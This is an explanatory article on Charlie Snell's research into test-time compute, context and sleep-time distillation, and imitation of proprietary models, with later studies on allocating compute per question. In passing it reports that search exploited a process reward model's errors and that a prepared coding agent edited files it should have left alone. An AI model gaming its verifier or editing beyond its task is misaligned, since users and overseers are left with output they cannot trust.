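# Charlie Snell on test-time compute and predicting the emergent capabilities of language models

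## Charlie Snell's research and the ideas it builds on

Charlie Snell is a computer scientist who works on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Snell mainly studies how to divide a fixed amount of computing power between training a model and running it. Two papers from this work bear on forecasts of AI progress. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters* (2025), Snell, Lee and colleagues measured when a model that computes for longer on each question beats a larger model. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), which Snell wrote with Eric Wallace, Dan Klein and Sergey Levine, gives a method for using weak models to predict when stronger ones will first manage a task.

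Snell began AI research as a second-year undergraduate at the University of California, Berkeley, and stayed on for a PhD under Klein. The early papers listed on an older version of Snell's homepage cover dialogue systems, reinforcement learning for text, and how a simple language network learns which words to attend to. Snell also wrote explainers on DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, for a Berkeley student group's blog. Snell was later a student researcher at Google DeepMind, and an OpenAI Superalignment Fellowship, a grant for graduate students working on the safety of advanced AI, funded part of the PhD. Snell completed it in spring 2026 with the thesis *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time*.

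By then Snell had a job in industry. A February 2026 copy of Snell's homepage lists the employer as Cursor, a company that makes an AI coding tool, and describes the work as training coding agents, models that edit files and run programs by themselves. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), published in March, lists Snell on the research team. Later that year Cursor announced a partnership with SpaceX because a shortage of computing power was holding back its training. SpaceX then bought the company, for $60 billion according to Asplund in *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*. Both records of Snell's job predate the sale, so they don't show whether Snell stayed.

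### Pretraining, loss and compute

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. It computes these probabilities using its parameters, which are adjustable numbers. Large models have billions of them. Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, sets the parameters' values. The training program runs the model on an enormous body of text, compares each prediction with the actual next token, and adjusts the parameters slightly to make that token more likely.

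Researchers count computation in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. Snell uses the common approximations that pretraining a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOPs and that generating text with it takes about 2N FLOPs per token. Pretraining a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens would thus take about 4.2 × 10²² FLOPs, three billion times more than the 1.4 × 10¹³ or so needed to generate an answer of 1,000 tokens. Pretraining is done only once, however, while the total compute used for generation grows with every answer.

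Researchers usually measure the progress of pretraining by the pretraining loss, which is the model's average error at predicting text. A lower loss means a more capable model. The error for each token is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 13.5 percent, for the correct token, and a loss of 1.7 nats corresponds to about 18 percent.

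Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, found that this loss falls along a power law as parameters, data and compute grow. In simplified form:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

Here C is the pretraining compute, E is a floor that the loss can't go below however much compute is used, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies the part of the loss above E by 10^(−α). If α is 0.05, for instance, ten times the compute removes about 11 percent of that part. The gains are predictable, but each one takes ten times as much compute as the last.

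Loss matters because lower loss generally goes with greater useful ability. Researchers at Cursor tested this for coding by giving a smaller open model extra pretraining on code at three levels of compute, then putting each version through the same run of reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The versions with lower loss ended with higher reward. These are only three data points from one model family, and a good average is a poor guide to any particular task. On some tasks, models score no better than chance for a long stretch while loss falls, and then start to improve.

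People can get a pretrained model to do a task in several ways. Few-shot prompting puts a few worked examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. Finetuning changes the parameters by training the model further on examples of the task. Users and developers can also use more test-time compute, the computation used to answer a question, for example by having the model write out its reasoning at length or produce many answers from which a program picks one.

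### The argument of the thesis

For some years, Snell writes, AI companies could rely on the power law and improve performance on almost every language task by putting more resources into pretraining. The thesis gives two reasons to expect this approach to fall short. First, the scaling laws assume an unlimited supply of data, but the text on the internet is finite. Second, performance on the hardest tasks, such as difficult mathematics and coding problems, rises so slowly with pretraining that reaching a reasonable level through pretraining alone would be impractical. Companies therefore need another way to use extra compute, preferably one that requires less new text.

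Snell proposes doing something similar for language to what game-playing programs have done with search. Deep Blue, the chess computer, searched through a tree of possible moves. AlphaGo combined this kind of search with a neural network, and it surpassed human players at Go only when the search ran on top of the network's first suggestions.

The premise about data rests on a 2022 projection by Pablo Villalobos and colleagues, and the premise about hard tasks rests on published benchmark results, so neither is the thesis's own finding. The motive is also in some tension with the results, because in the test-time compute experiments the extra computation helped least on the questions that were hardest for the model. Snell responds that those experiments used early methods. Later systems such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 learned through reinforcement learning to produce long chains of reasoning.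 Snell considers this a highly effective way to use test-time compute, though he says it is unclear how far the skill extends beyond the kinds of problems used in training.

### Why copying a stronger model did not work

Before turning to test-time compute, Snell's thesis rejects a cheaper alternative, finetuning small open models on the outputs of a stronger one. In early 2023 several groups did this with ChatGPT's outputs and reported near parity with it. If they had been right, nobody would have needed to pay for a strong model of their own. Arnav Gudibande, Eric Wallace, Snell and five co-authors tested the claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, and the thesis describes that study.

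For "The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs", Snell and his coauthors finetuned three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA with 7 and 13 billion, on between 0.3 million and 150 million tokens of imitation data. The broad data set came mainly from conversations with ChatGPT that users had posted online, about 50,000 of them after filtering. The narrow data set had 6,000 synthetic examples modeled on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. About 70 crowdworkers then compared the finetuned models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which were ChatGPT's.

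The copies looked excellent at first, and crowdworkers rated about 70 percent of the best model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But broad imitation did not improve scores on any of the benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics, and it lowered some of them. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 20 before finetuning and 15 after broad imitation, while ChatGPT scored 31. Finetuning LLaMA on the narrow data instead raised its score to 27.

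The models had learned to imitate ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA also did so 13 percent of the time, while the most heavily trained copy did so 81 percent of the time, close to the 83 percent agreement between two samples from ChatGPT. The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57 to 98 percent. Crowdworkers without expert knowledge mistook confident, well-organised answers for correct ones, and GPT-4, which the researchers also used as a judge, showed the same pattern. Imitation also had the benefit of making the copies less toxic, because they learned to decline certain requests as ChatGPT does. A larger base model, by contrast, improved all the scores.

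Snell concludes that massive pretraining is the only clear way to improve a model broadly. The experiment supports the narrower claim that imitation data amounting to less than a thousandth of the pretraining text does not transfer broad ability to models of this size. The researchers left open whether a far larger and more varied set of imitation data would. They also used model size as a proxy for the quality of the base model, although better data or a better design could raise quality too.

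The result for narrow training has held up. Cursor built Composer 2 by giving an open model, Kimi K2.5, further pretraining on code and then reinforcement learning on coding tasks. This raised the score on Cursor's own benchmark from 36.0 to 61.3, close to the 63.9 of OpenAI's much more general GPT-5.4. Cursor drew that benchmark from its own engineers' sessions, so it may favor a model trained in the same software, but the score on the public Terminal-Bench also rose, from 47.3 to 61.7. This training was not as cheap as people had hoped imitation would be. However, a little finetuning can greatly improve a model's performance on a single task, and the later work on predicting new abilities starts from that fact.

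### Doing the work before the question arrives

Test-time compute has two drawbacks that pretraining lacks. The user has to wait while the model works, and the model starts afresh each time, so ten questions about one document may require the same reasoning ten times. Training can remove some of the wait. Cursor penalised Composer 2 for long runs on a curve that flattens out, so an extra step added more to the penalty on a short task than on a long one, and the model learned to handle easy requests quickly and take longer over hard ones. Snell offers two methods that instead move work to before the question arrives.

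Context distillation stores the work in the parameters. Amanda Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic introduced it under that name in 2021, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, and Snell, Klein and Ruiqi Zhong developed a more general version in 2022. Their version begins with two copies of one model. The teacher copy gets a task together with full instructions or room for step-by-step reasoning, and writes an answer y. A small function f strips out the reasoning and keeps the final result. Finetuning then teaches the student copy to produce that result from a bare prompt. In symbols, the student's parameters change so as to maximise

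E over x and y of log P_student( f(y) | T_student(x) )

where x is a task drawn from a chosen distribution, T_student(x) is the same task in the short prompt, and y comes from the teacher's longer prompt. The only thing that separates teacher from student at the start is what each gets to see.

The main demonstration is adding numbers of up to eight digits. A small model that wrote out its working got 93 percent of the sums right. Its student, answering directly, went from 0 to 95 percent and used an eighth of the tokens. Two more conventional ways of training on the same data reached 72 and 61 percent. With an 11-billion-parameter model that could do a wider range of tasks, the gain on direct addition was much smaller, from 1 to 17 percent. That model's accuracy on simple word problems involving addition also rose, from 17 to 30 percent. Addition is a very regular task, and Snell only hopes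 that the result extends to realistic ones.

Sleep-time compute (2025), joint work with Kevin Lin and others, stores the results of computation as text, without changing the model's parameters. Many uses of a model involve a context c, such as a codebase or a document, that is available before the user's question q. While the system would otherwise be idle, the model reads c, draws inferences that might be useful, and writes a new version of the context, c′. It then answers q using c′ with a small token budget b, instead of the large budget B it would have needed using c.

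To test this, the researchers split existing mathematics problems into a context and a question that came later. In one problem, the context states that a juggler has 800 balls, that a quarter are tennis balls, that half of those are indigo and that a tenth of the indigo ones are marked. The question is how many marked indigo tennis balls there are. Preparation cut the number of test-time tokens needed for the same accuracy by a factor of about five on grade-school problems of this kind and on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, although o1 gained little. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13 percent on the grade-school problems and 18 percent on the AIME problems, at a similar test-time budget.

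The factor of five excludes the tokens spent on preparation, so whether the method saves money overall depends on how many questions share a context. Lin, Snell and colleagues assumed that a token costs ten times as much while a user is waiting as it does in idle time. If preparation takes s tokens and n questions follow, each question costs s/n + 10b with preparation and 10B without it, where b and B are the tokens used per question while the user waits. With ten questions per context, preparation cut the average cost per question by a factor of up to 2.5. With only one question, it was better to skip preparation.

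The method also does worse when the test-time budget is large. At the high end of the range, a model that saw the original context and the question together did slightly better on the grade-school problems, perhaps because prepared notes contain much that is irrelevant to the question. In a trial on software changes that touched three or more files, the prepared agent used up to about 1.5 times fewer tokens at low budgets but did worse at high ones, where it tended to edit files it should have left alone. The benefit was largest for questions that were easy to predict from the context. Split mathematics problems favor the method because the context already holds nearly everything except the final question, so the smaller saving on software is probably the better guide to ordinary use.

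Snell regards both methods as steps towards removing the distinction between training a model and using it. In the thesis's closing chapter, Snell calls for a single algorithm that keeps what a model works out while answering and gets better at such work over time, for designs that reason inside the network and write out less text, and for a general theory of how the different uses of compute trade off. As models become able to do more, Snell expects the choice between them to depend less on raw capability than on resources and constraints such as waiting time. Snell also sees hints of a longer-term shift in which developers use fewer FLOPs for pretraining and more for answering. Snell gives no dates for these expectations.

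## How a language model can use more compute on one question

*Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024 preprint; published in 2025) divides a question-answering system into two parts. The proposer is the language model that writes candidate answers, and the verifier is a model that estimates whether an answer, or a step of one, is correct. Extra test-time compute can let the proposer build on its earlier attempts or let the verifier guide a search through many candidates.

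The researchers tested both approaches on MATH, a benchmark of high-school competition problems, using 12,000 questions for training and 500 for testing. They chose mathematics because they expected extra computation to help most when a model already has the knowledge it needs and the hard part is drawing inferences from it. As their base model they used PaLM 2-S*, a Google language model that could solve some of the problems but had plenty of room to improve. Prompting alone did not make models of the time good at checking or correcting mathematical work, so the researchers finetuned versions of PaLM 2-S* for each task.

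### Searching with a verifier

The simplest method is best-of-N, in which the model makes N independent attempts at the question and the system keeps the one the verifier scores highest. Snell and colleagues used a weighted version, which adds up the scores of all attempts that reach the same answer and picks the answer with the highest total. If three attempts end in 12, with scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and a fourth ends in 15 with a score of 0.8, the system picks 12, because its total of 1.0 is higher than 0.8.

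Their verifier was a process reward model (PRM), which scores each step of a solution. They first trained one on PRM800K, a public set of human judgments on steps in GPT-4's solutions. Even best-of-N could exploit that PRM's errors, probably because PaLM 2's solutions differed from GPT-4's. The researchers then produced labels without human judges. The base model wrote 16 solutions to each training question. From each step of each solution, it wrote 16 continuations, called rollouts, and a program counted how many reached the correct answer. If 4 of the 16 did, the step's label was 0.25. Finetuning minimised the loss

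−( y log ŷ + (1 − y) log(1 − ŷ) )

where y is the label and ŷ is the PRM's prediction. A step's score therefore estimates the chance that the base model will finish the problem correctly from there. The method needs no human labels for the steps, but it does need questions with known answers. To score a whole solution, the researchers used the score of its last step, which worked better than the lowest score or the product of all the scores.

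Beam search uses the PRM while the model is still writing. It has two settings, the number of beams N and the beam width M. With N = 16 and M = 4, it works like this:

1. The model writes 16 candidate first steps.
2. The PRM scores each one.
3. The program keeps the best N/M, here four, and discards the rest.
4. The model writes four possible next steps for each survivor, which brings the number back to 16.

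The program repeats the last three steps until the solutions are complete or it has done 40 rounds. It then chooses among the final answers by weighted best-of-N.

Lookahead search is a variant meant to make the scores more accurate. Before the PRM scores a step, the model continues the solution for up to k more steps, and the PRM's score at the end becomes the score of the original step. The researchers counted the compute used as N × (k + 1) generations, where one generation is one sampled answer. With k = 3, the same compute budget therefore allows only a quarter as many beams.

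At small budgets, beam search was clearly more accurate than best-of-N. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at budgets approaching the maximum of 256 generations it often fell behind. Lookahead search generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. The likely reason is that a more thorough search for high PRM scores finds more answers that score well only because the PRM is wrong. Some beam search solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long.

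The effect depended on how hard the question was. Snell and colleagues sorted the test questions into five difficulty bins by how often the base model answered them correctly in a single try. In the two easiest bins, beam search became less accurate as the budget rose from 4 to 256 generations, while best-of-N did not. In the third and fourth bins, beam search consistently outperformed best-of-N. The researchers' explanation is that the PRM scores most answers to easy questions correctly, so further search mainly amplifies its mistakes. On harder questions, the model rarely produces a correct answer by chance, and searching with the PRM helps it find one. In the hardest bin, no method made much progress.

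### Revising earlier answers

The other approach changes the proposer. A revision model sees its earlier attempts at a question and writes a new one. To train it, the researchers sampled 64 answers to each question and put zero to four wrong answers before each correct one. They chose the last wrong answer to be the one whose text was closest to the correct answer, so that the model would learn to find and fix a mistake rather than ignore the earlier attempts and start again.

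In one example, the model had to compute f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0) for f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2). On its first attempt, it got f(−2) wrong and answered 8/3. On the second, it corrected that value but added incorrectly and answered 5. On the third, it gave the correct answer, 14/3.

Although the training examples had at most four earlier answers, the model could produce longer chains by looking only at the latest four, and its accuracy kept rising gradually after the fourth revision. The earlier answers in its training data were always wrong, but in use some were right, and the model turned about 38 percent of correct answers back into wrong ones. The researchers therefore chose among all the answers in a chain, by majority vote or with a verifier, instead of taking the last one. The original PRM worked less well on the revision model's answers, so they trained a separate verifier that scored complete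 answers. They also tried to improve the revision model with a simple form of reinforcement learning, but this made it worse, and its accuracy fell substantially as it made more revisions.

The original revision model was slightly more accurate when it wrote N answers in sequence than when it wrote them independently, in parallel. A system can also combine the two, for example by splitting 128 generations into 16 separate chains of eight instead of using a single chain of 128 revisions. Parallel attempts are more likely to cover different approaches to a problem, while revisions improve an approach that is already roughly right. When a verifier chose the answer from 128 generations, revisions alone worked best on easy questions and a mixture worked best on harder ones.

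### Matching the method to the question

Since no method was best everywhere, Snell and colleagues proposed choosing one for each question. They define the compute-optimal allocation as

θ*(q, N) = argmax over θ of E[ 1 if y = y*(q), otherwise 0 ], with y drawn from Target(θ, N, q)

Here q is the question, N is the budget and y*(q) is the correct answer. θ stands for the settings, such as the search method or the ratio of sequential to parallel attempts, and Target(θ, N, q) is the distribution of answers the system produces with those settings. The expected value is the system's accuracy on that question, so the formula gives the settings that maximize it.

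Finding the best settings for a new question would require knowing its answer, so Snell and his colleagues approximated them by choosing the best settings for each difficulty bin and compute budget. They chose the settings on half of a bin's questions, measured accuracy on the other half, then swapped the halves and averaged the results. With 500 test questions in five bins, each choice was based on only about 50 questions.

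For search, compute-optimal allocation with 16 generations came close to the accuracy of best-of-N with 64. For revisions, it beat 256 parallel samples with only 64 generations. The abstracts of the preprint and of the version that Snell and colleagues published in 2025 both describe the improvement in efficiency as "more than 4×", but the preprint's discussion section gives a factor of 2 to 4. The 2 to 4 range is the better summary because the fourfold improvement appeared only at some budgets, and for search the accuracy was close but not equal.

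These figures also leave out the compute needed to estimate how difficult a question is. The researchers used 2,048 samples per question for this, eight times their largest search budget. In one version they checked the samples against the correct answers. In the other they averaged the PRM's scores for the samples, which a system could do without knowing the answers. The two versions gave similar results, although at large budgets search gained less with the PRM's estimates. Using 64 generations instead of 256 saves 192 per question, so a system would have to answer the same question about 11 times to make up for the 2,048 samples. Snell and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest reusing the samples in the search or training a model to predict difficulty directly. They tested neither idea, so the fourfold figure is an estimate of what could be saved if the difficulty were already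 known.

### Later tests with other models

Edward Beeching, Lewis Tunstall and Sasha Rush repeated the search experiments with open models in Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models* (2024). Snell and his co-author Aviral Kumar had shared details of the original experiments with them. With a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, beam search with 4 generations was as accurate as best-of-N with 16, and beam search with 16 was as accurate as best-of-N with 256. Beam search again did worse than best-of-N on easy questions at large budgets. Unlike in the original experiments, it remained more accurate overall and also improved accuracy on the hardest bin of questions.

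The Hugging Face team found that all the remaining candidates in a beam search could descend from one highly scored step. Their remedy, diverse verifier tree search (DVTS), divides the beams into groups that search independently. DVTS did better than ordinary beam search when both used a lot of compute, particularly on easy and medium questions.

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, tested a wider range of models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with several publicly available PRMs. The best method depended heavily on the PRM. With two of the PRM families, best-of-N usually beat search, which sometimes did worse than a majority vote, but search did better with two others. Snell and colleagues had trained their PRM on the base model's own solutions, while the public PRMs had been trained on other models' solutions and often scored unfamiliar ones inaccurately.

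Liu and colleagues also changed how they measured difficulty. Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model they tested, had a success rate above 80 percent on 76 percent of the questions. Dividing the questions into five equal bins would therefore have spread these across at least three difficulty levels. They used fixed thresholds instead, calling a question easy if the model solved it at least half the time and hard if it did so less than 10 percent of the time. The best methods they found appear below beside the earlier results.

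| Models | Easy questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S* (Snell and colleagues) | Best-of-N at large budgets | Beam search, with little progress in the hardest bin |
| Llama 1B (Hugging Face) | DVTS at large budgets | Beam search |
| Below 7B (Liu and colleagues) | Best-of-N | Beam search |
| 7B to 32B (Liu and colleagues) | DVTS | DVTS for medium questions, beam search for hard ones |
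| 72B (Liu and colleagues) | Best-of-N | Best-of-N |

The finding that harder questions favor beam search therefore held for small and medium-sized models with a suitable PRM, but not for the largest. Liu and colleagues suggest that large models reason well enough without a verifier's help at every step. They also report that extra compute helps less as models grow. It raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama from 26.0 to 66.2 percent and that of Qwen2.5-72B from 83.8 to 91.8 percent. But it removed 54 percent of the small model's errors and 49 percent of the large one's, so much of the difference in gains is because the large model had fewer errors to fix.

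A broader comparison found less reason to adapt the method to the question. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight newer open models, six of them specially trained in reasoning, on AIME and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. With a large budget, a majority vote over many answers was the best choice for every type of model, and the paper's final recommendations did not depend on how hard the question was. Beam search stayed flat or got worse as the number of beams increased. The study doesn't directly test the earlier result, because its beam search ranked partial answers by the probability the model gave them and did not use a PRM.

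Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?*, chose a method for each problem without first taking thousands of samples. They prompted the language model itself to pick best-of-N, beam search or lookahead search, along with tools such as an arithmetic check. After ten rounds, a PRM selected the final answer. This raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama from 43.8 percent with a single direct answer to 65.4 percent. Using the PRM to choose among ten ordinary answers gave only limited gains, so the number of attempts doesn't explain the whole improvement, although each adaptive round could also use more compute than an ordinary answer. The gains were smaller at the highest difficulty level, where the PRM was less reliable.

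None of these studies trained a new revision model, so they don't provide a comparable test of the revision result, which was the clearer of the two fourfold savings in compute.

### How many attempts each question should get

Snell and colleagues gave every question the same amount of compute and changed only how the system used it. Agarwal and colleagues summarise the result as short inference for easy questions and deeper inference for hard ones, but varying the amount of compute per question is a separate idea, which several groups tested in 2026.

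Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, explains why giving the hardest questions the most compute can be a mistake. Suppose that a model solves a question with probability p on each independent attempt, and that a question counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. After k attempts, one more raises the chance of having solved it by

p(1 − p)^k

After k attempts at a question, one more attempt raises the chance of solving it most when the success rate per attempt, p, is 1/(k + 1). After 15 attempts, another adds about 2.4 percentage points if the success rate is 1 in 16, but only 0.1 points if it is 1 in 1,000. It adds almost nothing if the rate is one half, because the model has almost certainly solved the question already. The best allocation therefore favors questions of intermediate difficulty and gives little compute to those too hard to solve within the available budget.

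Bae used stored samples from earlier experiments to measure how close rules that give harder questions more attempts come to the best possible allocation, at an average of 16 attempts per question. On sets of questions that suited the model, the best published rule achieved at least half of the possible improvement over equal allocation. On hard sets, it achieved at most 13 percent of the possible improvement, even though Bae supplied it with the true success rates.

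A system can also learn a good allocation from data. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026) calculated the best number of samples for each training question, then trained a small classifier to predict that number from easily computed features such as the question's length. As Bae's formula predicts, the best allocations gave one sample to easy and intractable questions and more to those in between. At an average budget of three samples per question on MATH, the classifier beat equal allocation by 5 to 6 points for three different models. Equal allocation was a weak baseline, however, because the available budgets were 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, so it could use only two samples per question, and a majority vote between two answers is little better than a single answer. Against random allocation with about the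 same average number of samples, the gain was around 4 points. The test also used only 200 MATH questions, a fifth of them held out from training.

*Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Adaptive Test-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes a method that uses the disagreement among a question's sampled answers to decide which questions get more samples. It needs no trained predictor. Across five open models, the method beat equal allocation on average, mainly at budgets of around four to eight samples per question.

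How well such methods work depends on how much information the system has about the questions. In another of Bae's experiments, a perfect checker confirmed each correct answer, so the system could stop working on that question. When the system also had a related model's past results on the same questions, it solved 27 percent of the hardest set, compared with 14 percent when it tried the unsolved questions in turn. Without such information, no policy did better than trying them in turn. Difficulty ratings by strong language models that had read only the problem text helped the weakest models little, adding at most 1.7 points, and had a correlation of at most 0.40 with those models' success rates. Zhai and colleagues' more encouraging result came from models that solved about half of the questions, so difficulty predictions that take little compute may work for questions within a model's abilities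 and fail for those at the limit of its abilities.

Reasoning models do not yet seem to make these decisions well by themselves. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, gave seven of them exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions with one token budget for the whole exam. The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given, used fewer tokens on later ones and took little account of how many points each was worth. On the 20-question exams, the five models the researchers ran locally did substantial work on only 40 percent of the questions. When asked to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but still did not favor questions worth more points.

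Studies also disagree somewhat on whether extra compute helps on hard questions at all. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) reports that using 15 to 20 times the compute of a single reasoned answer raised accuracy by 2.2 points on easy tasks, 8.5 on medium ones and 9.0 on hard ones. The gain on hard tasks contrasts with the lack of progress in Snell and colleagues' hardest bin. But the models already solved 8.4 percent of those hard tasks with a single answer. If every task had that success rate, 16 independent attempts would include at least one correct answer about 75 percent of the time, and a good verifier could pick it out. At a success rate of 0.1 percent, the chance of getting at least one correct answer would be 1.6 percent.

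## When longer thinking can replace a larger model

A developer with extra compute can pretrain a larger model or let a smaller one work longer on each question. Snell and colleagues compared the two options at equal total FLOPs, counting both pretraining and answering questions.

### The exchange rate

Pretraining a model with N parameters on D_pre tokens takes X = 6 · N · D_pre FLOPs. If the model then generates D_inf tokens in total while in use, that takes another Y = 2 · N · D_inf FLOPs.

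A model with M times the parameters, trained on the same text and answering the same questions, costs M times as much on both counts, or M(X + Y). If the small model instead multiplies its compute in use by k, its total is X + kY. The two totals are equal when

k = M + (M − 1) · X/Y = M + 3(M − 1)/R

Here R is the inference ratio, D_inf/D_pre, and the 3 appears because a token takes three times as many FLOPs in pretraining as in generation. The first term, M, accounts for the greater compute the larger model needs to generate each token. The second is the pretraining compute the developer avoided, divided among all the tokens the model generates. As R rises, that compute is divided among more tokens, so k falls towards M.

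Snell and colleagues set M at about 14 and tried three values of R:

| Inference ratio R | Calculation | Compute per question, as a multiple of one answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 14 + 39/0.16 | about 258 |
| 0.79 | 14 + 39/0.79 | about 63 |
| 22 | 14 + 39/22 | about 16 |

These multiples are close to 256, 64 and 16, the budgets in many of the earlier experiments, which probably explains the unusual values of R.

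At R = 0.16, a model pretrained on a trillion tokens that gives 1,000-token answers would answer 160 million questions, and could make 258 attempts at each with the same total compute as the larger model. At R = 22, it would answer 22 billion questions and could make only 16 attempts at each. Snell and colleagues expect large commercial services to have an R well above 1. They expect a low R when a developer uses a model's answers to improve the model itself, because generating those answers takes far fewer tokens than pretraining.

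### Which option won

The small model, PaLM 2-S*, used the compute-optimal allocation for each difficulty bin. The larger model answered each question once by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at every step.

When R was low, longer thinking generally beat the larger model in the three easiest bins and sometimes in the fourth. As R rose, it stayed ahead on easy questions but fell behind the larger model on harder ones. In the hardest bin, extra attempts helped very little, and pretraining was the better use of compute.

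If the small model solves a question once in 10,000 tries, even 258 independent attempts include a correct answer only 2.5 percent of the time, and a larger model can easily beat that.

Later writers have sometimes overstated the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) credits Snell and colleagues with showing that, on hard reasoning tasks, a small model with k times the inference compute can match a model with k times the parameters. In the experiment, the larger model did better on the hardest questions. Extra compute also did not replace parameters one for one, since the small model always had more than 14 times the compute per question, and 258 times at low R.

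### What the comparison leaves out

The larger model used no test-time compute. A developer could also let it make several attempts, and large models still gained from this in the later tests with open models. The experiment therefore compares two extremes, and a mixture might beat both.

The comparison also depends on how the larger model is scaled up. Snell and colleagues multiplied the parameters by 14 and kept the training text fixed, as Meta had done with its LLaMA models, and left other ways of growing a model to future work. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, parameters and data would instead grow together, each by a factor of about 3.7. Such a model would take the same compute to pretrain as the 14-fold one but only 3.7 times the small model's compute per token in use, so the formula would become k = 3.7 + 39/R. At R = 0.16 this changes little, since the small model would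 still get about 247 attempts. At R = 22 it would get between five and six attempts instead of 16. The published comparison therefore probably favors the small model too much under the conditions of a large commercial service.

Some of the small model's compute is also left out. The budgets include sampled answers but not the compute used by the verifier. A verifier as large as the model needs about as many FLOPs to read a token as the model needs to write it, so including the verifier could roughly halve the number of attempts. The total also omits the samples that the researchers used to sort questions by difficulty. The figure of 2N FLOPs per token omits attention, the operation that relates each token to earlier ones, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) includes attention in its compute formula.

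All of this evidence comes from one model family on one mathematics benchmark. Thinking longer can't give a small model facts it never learned, so it is likely to be a much worse substitute for a larger model on questions of knowledge.

### Training on the improved answers

If developers shift compute from pretraining to answering questions, Snell and colleagues propose distilling the improved answers back into the model, so that it gives them without the longer thinking, and then repeating the process. This is the low-R case, where trading pretraining for longer thinking works best.

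In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, the Oxford researcher Toby Ord (2025) describes how such a loop worked in AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from DeepMind. A search that called the neural network thousands of times chose better moves than the network could alone. Training then taught the network to predict those moves, and the improved network guided the next round of search. After 40 days and 29 million games, the program was rated 5,185, compared with the low 3,000s for the best human players. Without search, the final network was rated 3,055. Distillation had produced a professional-level player from scratch, but nearly all of the program's lead over people still depended on computation during the game.

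A game of Go has a clear winner, which gives the loop a reliable signal. Mathematics and programming often provide such a signal too, but most writing does not. Ord warns that with language models the loop's gains could level off quickly, or each step could require a larger model. In October 2025 he knew of no laboratory that had made the loop work, though partial versions existed, such as OpenAI's reported use of o1 to produce training data for its successor, o3.

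### Planning training and use together

In the thesis, Snell asks for a general "complexity theory" of language models, named after the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they require. It would cover waiting time, data and the breadth of a model's tasks as well as FLOPs. Snell wants it partly as a basis for financial and policy decisions.

One piece of such a theory appeared a month before the thesis. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, asked what model a developer should train when each question will get many attempts. They extended the usual scaling law with a term for the number of attempts, k:

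L(N, D, k) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. L measures failure on a task as the average of −log(pass@k), where pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. The other letters are constants fitted to experiments. The developer minimises L within fixed budgets for training compute (6ND) and inference compute (2Nk). Halving N therefore allows twice as many training tokens and twice as many attempts.

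Roberts and colleagues fitted this law, and a second one that models accuracy directly, to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Under both laws, the best choice was a much smaller model trained on many more tokens per parameter than the roughly 20 in Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. To check the forecast, they trained 21 such models. On all eight tasks, the best of these beat the best conventionally trained model at the same two budgets. On simple reasoning questions, a model with 37 million parameters scored 57.9 percent and one with 901 million scored 18.4 percent. The inference budget allowed the small model about 27 attempts and the large one only one. The advantage remained after finetuning, although the optimal amount of extra training shrank somewhat.

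This supports the direction of Snell and colleagues' result and corrects part of its design by giving the small model its own best training plan. But pass@k is realistic only if correct answers can always be recognised, and real verifiers make mistakes. The models were also tiny and the tasks easy, yet every base model scored below 1 percent on one set of science questions. The law takes the training and inference budgets as given, so a developer can't use it to divide a single sum between them. It also calls for large amounts of training text, whose limited supply is already a concern in the thesis. A 37-million-parameter model at this training budget needs about 115 billion tokens, or 3,100 per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters trained at that ratio would need 310 trillion tokens.

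### Reasoning models and agents

The experiments with PaLM 2 predate reasoning models such as o1, which OpenAI announced in September 2024. In an OpenAI chart that Ord reproduces, o1's accuracy on a hard mathematics test rises both with more reinforcement learning and with more compute per question. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, finds that since January 2025 progress has come increasingly from such training and from compute at the time of use, and less from model size alone.

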